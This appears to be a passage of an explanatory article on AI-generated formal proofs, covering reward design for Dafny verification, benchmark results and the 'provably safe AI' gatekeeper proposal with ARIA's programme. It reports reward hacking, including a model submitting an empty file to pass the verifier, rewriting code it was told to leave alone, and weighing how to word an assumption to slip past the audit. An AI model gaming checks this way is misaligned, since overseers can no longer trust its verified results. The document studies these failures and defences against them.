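An audit then checks every submission for two kinds of cheating. It compares the specification, clause by clause, with the original. It also searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as `assume`, unless they were already in the task. The final score is:

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof assumes something it should prove) + 2 (if the program verifies and passes the audit)

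Ma and colleagues use linear search as an example task. Removing its body leaves three obligations open, which are its postconditions. Possible submissions would score as follows.

| Submission | Ω | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program with a complete proof | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Correct loop, but no invariant about earlier elements | 2/3 | none | 0.67 |
| Third postcondition deleted, program always returns the array's length | at most 1 | −1 | at most 0 |
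| Specification unchanged, `assume false` instead of a proof | 1 | −3 | −2 |

A model that submits nothing gets −1.5. Without that penalty, models learned early in training to stop submitting, since most of their attempts scored close to zero. A complete proof scores higher than any partial one, and an honest attempt scores at least as high as any submission that changes the specification. A submission that assumes its conclusion scores lower than submitting nothing.

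The ratio only roughly measures quality. A program that always returns the array's length, with the specification left intact, also meets two of the three postconditions and scores 0.67. It is wrong whenever x is in the array, yet it scores the same as a correct program with an incomplete proof. Because full verification earns a bonus of 2, both programs still score well below a fully verified one.

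The audit has to override the verifier because a program can verify without solving the task. In one logged repair episode, the model rewrote a loop it was supposed to leave alone, and two turns later it submitted an essentially empty file. Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove, but the submission failed the audit and scored −0.6. On its next turn, the model restored the original program, added the right invariant and scored 3. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, the share fell almost to zero.

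### How much the graded reward helped

DafnyBench is a collection of nearly 800 human-written Dafny programs, most of them short. Ma and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B on about five-sixths of them and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of test tasks on which the final program passed both verification and the audit.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
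|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference proofs (supervised) | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 for a sound proof and 0 otherwise | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, graded score | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The comparison with the binary reward is the most informative because the two runs otherwise used the same settings. The difference is about two programs on annotation repair and 28 out of 124 on code generation. Attempts to write a program and its proof together fail more often, so more groups consist entirely of failures. The model learns nothing from such a group with a binary reward, but the graded score can still rank the attempts. Supervised training did worse than no training. Ma and colleagues think that finished proofs show the model what a good result looks like, but not what to try after an error.

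Some of the 93.5% comes from a second model. Ma and colleagues first trained a copy on annotation repair alone, froze it, and had it rewrite the annotations of every program the main model submitted, counting the better of the two scores. Without the second model, the result was 88.7%. The figures are also slightly inflated because, for every method, they come from whichever checkpoint did best on the test tasks. Even so, 93.5% is close to the 97.6% that Claude Opus 4.7 achieved under the same conditions.

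The other benchmark, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), adds a formal specification of the correct behaviour to each of 500 reported issues in Python projects. In one issue, the tops of histograms are cut off because the plotting library computes the limits of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its sides. The model writes a small Python program to meet the specification, and a verifier called Nagini checks it, using assumptions in place of the existing functions that the program calls.

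On SWE-Proof, training raised the success rate in code generation from 56.3% to 100%. The paper gives a test set of 109 issues, but neither 56.3% nor the 87.5% reported without the helper corresponds to a whole number of issues out of 109. Both figures fit a set of 32, so the 100% may be based on fewer than 109 issues.

### From a verified program to a working patch

A verified model of a fix doesn't repair the project itself. In a further experiment, the agent also had to edit the real code, and an issue counted as resolved only if the code passed the project's own tests, which the agent never saw. Training raised the share of test issues resolved from 59.6% to 72.5%. The projects' tests also supplied part of the reward during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

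In the last round of testing, the agent produced a verified program for 95 of the 109 issues and a working patch for 79. So at least 16 issues had a verified program but no working patch.

This difference mixes two problems that the results don't separate, so it doesn't measure the size of the specification gap. The specification may have left out something that the tests check, or it may have been fine and the agent's patch didn't do what its verified program did. No proof connects the patch to the verified program. The second problem violates a different premise, that the code that runs is the code the proof is about.

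The specification gap probably also looks unusually small here, because the agent that wrote *SWE-Proof*'s specifications could see the correct patch and the hidden tests. It adjusted each specification until a program that met it should pass those tests. Someone who starts from a bug report has neither the patch nor the tests. Passing the tests doesn't prove a patch correct, either. In *SWE-Proof*'s evaluation of Claude Opus 4.8, about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still had a counterexample.

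### A weak specification passes the audit

The audit compares a submission with the specification that the author supplied, so it can't catch a fault in that specification. Under Ma and colleagues' reward, the Cowbell Packing program that returns 0 would score 3, the maximum, because it meets every proof obligation, leaves the specification unchanged and adds no assumptions.

This probably affects the DafnyBench results, since fewer than half of the benchmark's examples passed Zeng and colleagues' test for complete specifications. In code generation, the model doesn't see the original program, and it can get a full score with a different program that does less. The 93.5% measures how often the model met the specifications, and nobody has checked how many of its programs do what the originals did.

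A specification can also be too strong for any program to meet. One DafnyBench task asks for a whole number z whose square lies strictly between x and y, for any x and y that differ by more than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model worked this out, explained it in a comment and wrote `assume false`. Dafny reported success. The audit rejected the assumption and also found a method missing, which brought the score to −3. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. The reward scheme had no provision for reporting a faulty task, whereas AlphaProof could earn its reward by disproving a false statement.

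People therefore have to find bad specifications before training starts. Tan relied on a model's ratings to do this. SWE-Proof used stricter tests. The correct program had to verify, while the original buggy program and most versions with one small deliberate change had to fail. Language-model auditors then tried to write a wrong program that would still verify.

Those tests need a known correct program, which a new task doesn't have. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specification for each SWE-Proof issue, 56% of the specifications passed the creators' audit. The model resolved no more issues with them than it did without a specification. When it received a correct specification, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Its faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

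## The proposal to require proofs of safety from AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's actions in the world as well as the programs it writes. A verifier would block any output that lacked a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual work). Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches, some of which accept a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

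There is good evidence that proofs can make software more secure. Proofs about physical effects also need assumptions about the world that no proof checker can test. A UK programme set up to demonstrate such guarantees has since moved its main focus to cybersecurity.

### How the gatekeeper would work

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, an output meets the specification.

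The world model doesn't have to make a single prediction. It can give probabilities for some events and, where nobody knows the odds, a set of possibilities. The verifier must then establish, for every model m in the set, that

P_m(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε

where ε is the risk that people have agreed to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, so that the verifier checks every behaviour in the set and doesn't have to predict which one will occur.

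Tegmark and Omohundro would build the checks into hardware. Chips would run only code that carries a proof of its safety, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers would check formal rules before acting. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also suggested outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling drugs without them.

As in the earlier cases, people could use the work of an AI they don't trust, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. Checkers can have bugs, as the false Collatz disproof showed, but the idea of checking an untrusted AI's proofs is still the best-supported part of the argument.

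### An insulin pump

Suppose a neural network reads a glucose sensor and recommends doses to an insulin pump. This is an invented example, far simpler than a real pump. A small Dafny method sits between the network and the pump:

```
method Dose(requested: int, recent: int, maxDose: int, maxTotal: int)
  returns (d: int)
  requires 0 <= maxDose
  requires 0 <= recent <= maxTotal
  ensures 0 <= d <= maxDose
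  ensures recent + d <= maxTotal
{
  d := requested;
  if d > maxDose { d := maxDose; }
  if d > maxTotal - recent { d := maxTotal - recent; }
  if d < 0 { d := 0; }
}
```

Here `requested` is the network's recommendation and `recent` is the insulin already given over some period. Dafny can prove that the dose stays within both limits whatever the network recommends. But a method that always returned 0 would also verify, and it would leave a patient who depends on the pump without insulin.

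What matters to the patient is the glucose level, and a claim about that needs a world model. A very crude one is

next level = g + r − s · d

where g is the current level, d is the dose, s is how far one unit of insulin lowers the level, and r is the change from everything else. Suppose the sensor's reading m is within e of g, r is at least r_min, and s is at most s_max. In the worst case, the next level is m − e + r_min − s_max · d. It therefore stays at or above a lower limit L if

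d ≤ (m − e + r_min − L) / s_max

In the model, a program that obeys this rule provably keeps the level from falling below L. Suppose the program gives the largest dose the rule allows. If the sensor reads too high by e + x, the level can fall to L − x. If one unit lowers the level by s_max + y, the level can fall to L − y · d. Neither case contradicts the theorem, because each violates one of its assumptions.

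| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The program never requests a dose above the limits | a proof about the code |
| The pump delivers the dose that the program requests | engineering tests |
| The sensor's error is at most e | measurements of the sensor |
| The patient responds within the assumed range | measurements of patients |
| The level never falls below L | a proof that assumes all of the above |

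### Is the model accurate enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can model the most serious threats well enough for such proofs. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting whether a new virus is dangerous could require simulating years of activity in many of them.

That standard is too demanding for many uses. Engineers design bridges using equations and measured properties of materials, without simulating every atom. The pump's model could likewise work with a few measured ranges. But those measurements come from particular sensors and patients, so someone has to judge whether they apply to the next patient.

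Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

Wider ranges make the pump's assumptions more likely to be true but also make safety harder to prove. If the pump must also keep the glucose level from rising above an upper limit H, the dose must be at least (m + e + r_max − H) / s_min. As the ranges widen, the smallest permitted dose rises and the largest falls, until no dose satisfies both rules.

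Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the world model allows. They reply more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

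The proposal also includes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the pump's readings left the predicted range, a simpler backup controller would take over, since switching the pump off could itself be dangerous. However, the monitor might react only after a bad dose, and it would miss a sensor error that kept the readings within the expected range. A second sensor would help. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses, but this calculation doesn't hold if the same fault can affect both.

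Even a correct model may not describe the particular machine a user has. A manufacturer could supply a valid proof with a pump that has a faulty part or a hidden back door. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that other organizations need good reason to believe a proof is about the system they are using. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but they list proofs of tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

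Some people who warn about superintelligence reject the demand for proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a proof about an AI's real-world behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works. The earlier paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Goertzel's warning that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. Omohundro, however, considers known physics accurate enough for everyday conditions. For the pump, at least, a faulty sensor is a much more likely problem than new physics.

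### Can a specification define harm?

The rule "Never give harmful advice" is hard to turn into a formula because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but an AI trained to reduce complaints might learn to discourage people from complaining.

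Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". This limit might suit a system that only offers extra suggestions, but it would be far too weak for the pump, because doing nothing would harm the patient and even a bad controller might do better.

Harm to other people's systems is hard to specify even when only software is involved. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. A proof that rules this out would need a model of every system the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

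Existing safety rules may not be enough when the designer is untrusted. An engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that did while following every rule in a design manual, because the rules are written for designers who want it to stand. In reply, Omohundro agrees that current engineering rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries and wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. Including all those actions makes the specification longer and harder to review.

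Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier requirements, such as preventing anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials. Proving this property would be useful, but it would not rule out access by someone using a stolen password.

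### Do the proofs exist, and can anyone find them?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. They conclude that if a system has no proof of safety, there must be a way to make it unsafe. But the unsafe situation may exist only in the model. If the pump's ranges are too wide, no proof exists, even if every real patient is safe. The theorem also doesn't limit how long a proof can be.

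Finding proofs has become much easier since 2023, as multimillion-line proofs about compiled software show. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected this, partly because a prover can divide a theorem into lemmas, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 later did.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily, so they expect the powerful systems that people deploy to be ordinary programs. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would extract them as code. Tegmark's talk describes a small success, in which an automated tool extracted Python code from a neural network that adds numbers, and the researchers then proved the algorithm correct in Dafny. Nobody knows whether this would work for the abilities of a whole language model.

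### Secure software from untrusted models

The more modest version of the proposal uses untrusted AI to build secure software and hardware. The specification then describes a program or a device, so it doesn't need a definition of harm or a model of society. Omohundro told critics that the aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks.

A proof that a DNA synthesis machine never makes a harmful sequence would require a theory of which sequences are harmful. Omohundro proposes proving instead that the machine makes only sequences with a digital signature from an approved authority. People would still have to decide which sequences are safe, but an attacker couldn't bypass their decision by changing the software.

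There is practical evidence for this approach. According to Ammann, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by security testers in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, on real systems that included a helicopter with people on board. However, the guarantee covers only the software. Engineers used formal checks on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but these checked for design errors in that system and couldn't guarantee a safe landing.

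A proof about generated code also does not establish anything about the neural network that wrote it. The theorem about `Dose` covers every input that meets the two preconditions. Because the theorem does not refer to the method's author, the proof is valid even if a malicious model wrote the method, but it gives no evidence about what that model will do next. The same model could write a correct pump controller and then give the patient dangerous advice in a chat.

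Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but says that many papers substantially over-claim. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "only path" in the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, since the paper's most practical examples protect only against particular attacks.

### What ARIA's programme has done

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) described nine teams working on applications.

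By that November, ARIA had cancelled a strand for developing specialized AI models. It moved the strand's £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

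ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications that control physical systems, though the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This seriously weakens the original plan, because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run equally dangerous models without one.

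Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely. It puts cybersecurity first and lists medical-device controllers among possible later applications. It also says that how much AI can help with proofs still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. Even if the checker catches every false proof, a model can still propose a misleading specification or do poor work.

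ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents it as an open question whether AI-written proofs can secure critical industrial software at a useful scale and speed. Success would address only part of the danger, so ARIA (2026) describes the goal as reducing the openings that software gives attackers.

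The clearest results on physical systems come from a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now developing systems with industrial partners. The project supports the claim that people can model such operations formally, but it hasn't yet produced a guarantee about a working supply chain.

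ARIA attributes its change of direction to the pace of AI progress, not to failed attempts at proofs about physical systems. The change is therefore only weak evidence that such proofs are impossible, but the programme will no longer run the larger test it had planned.
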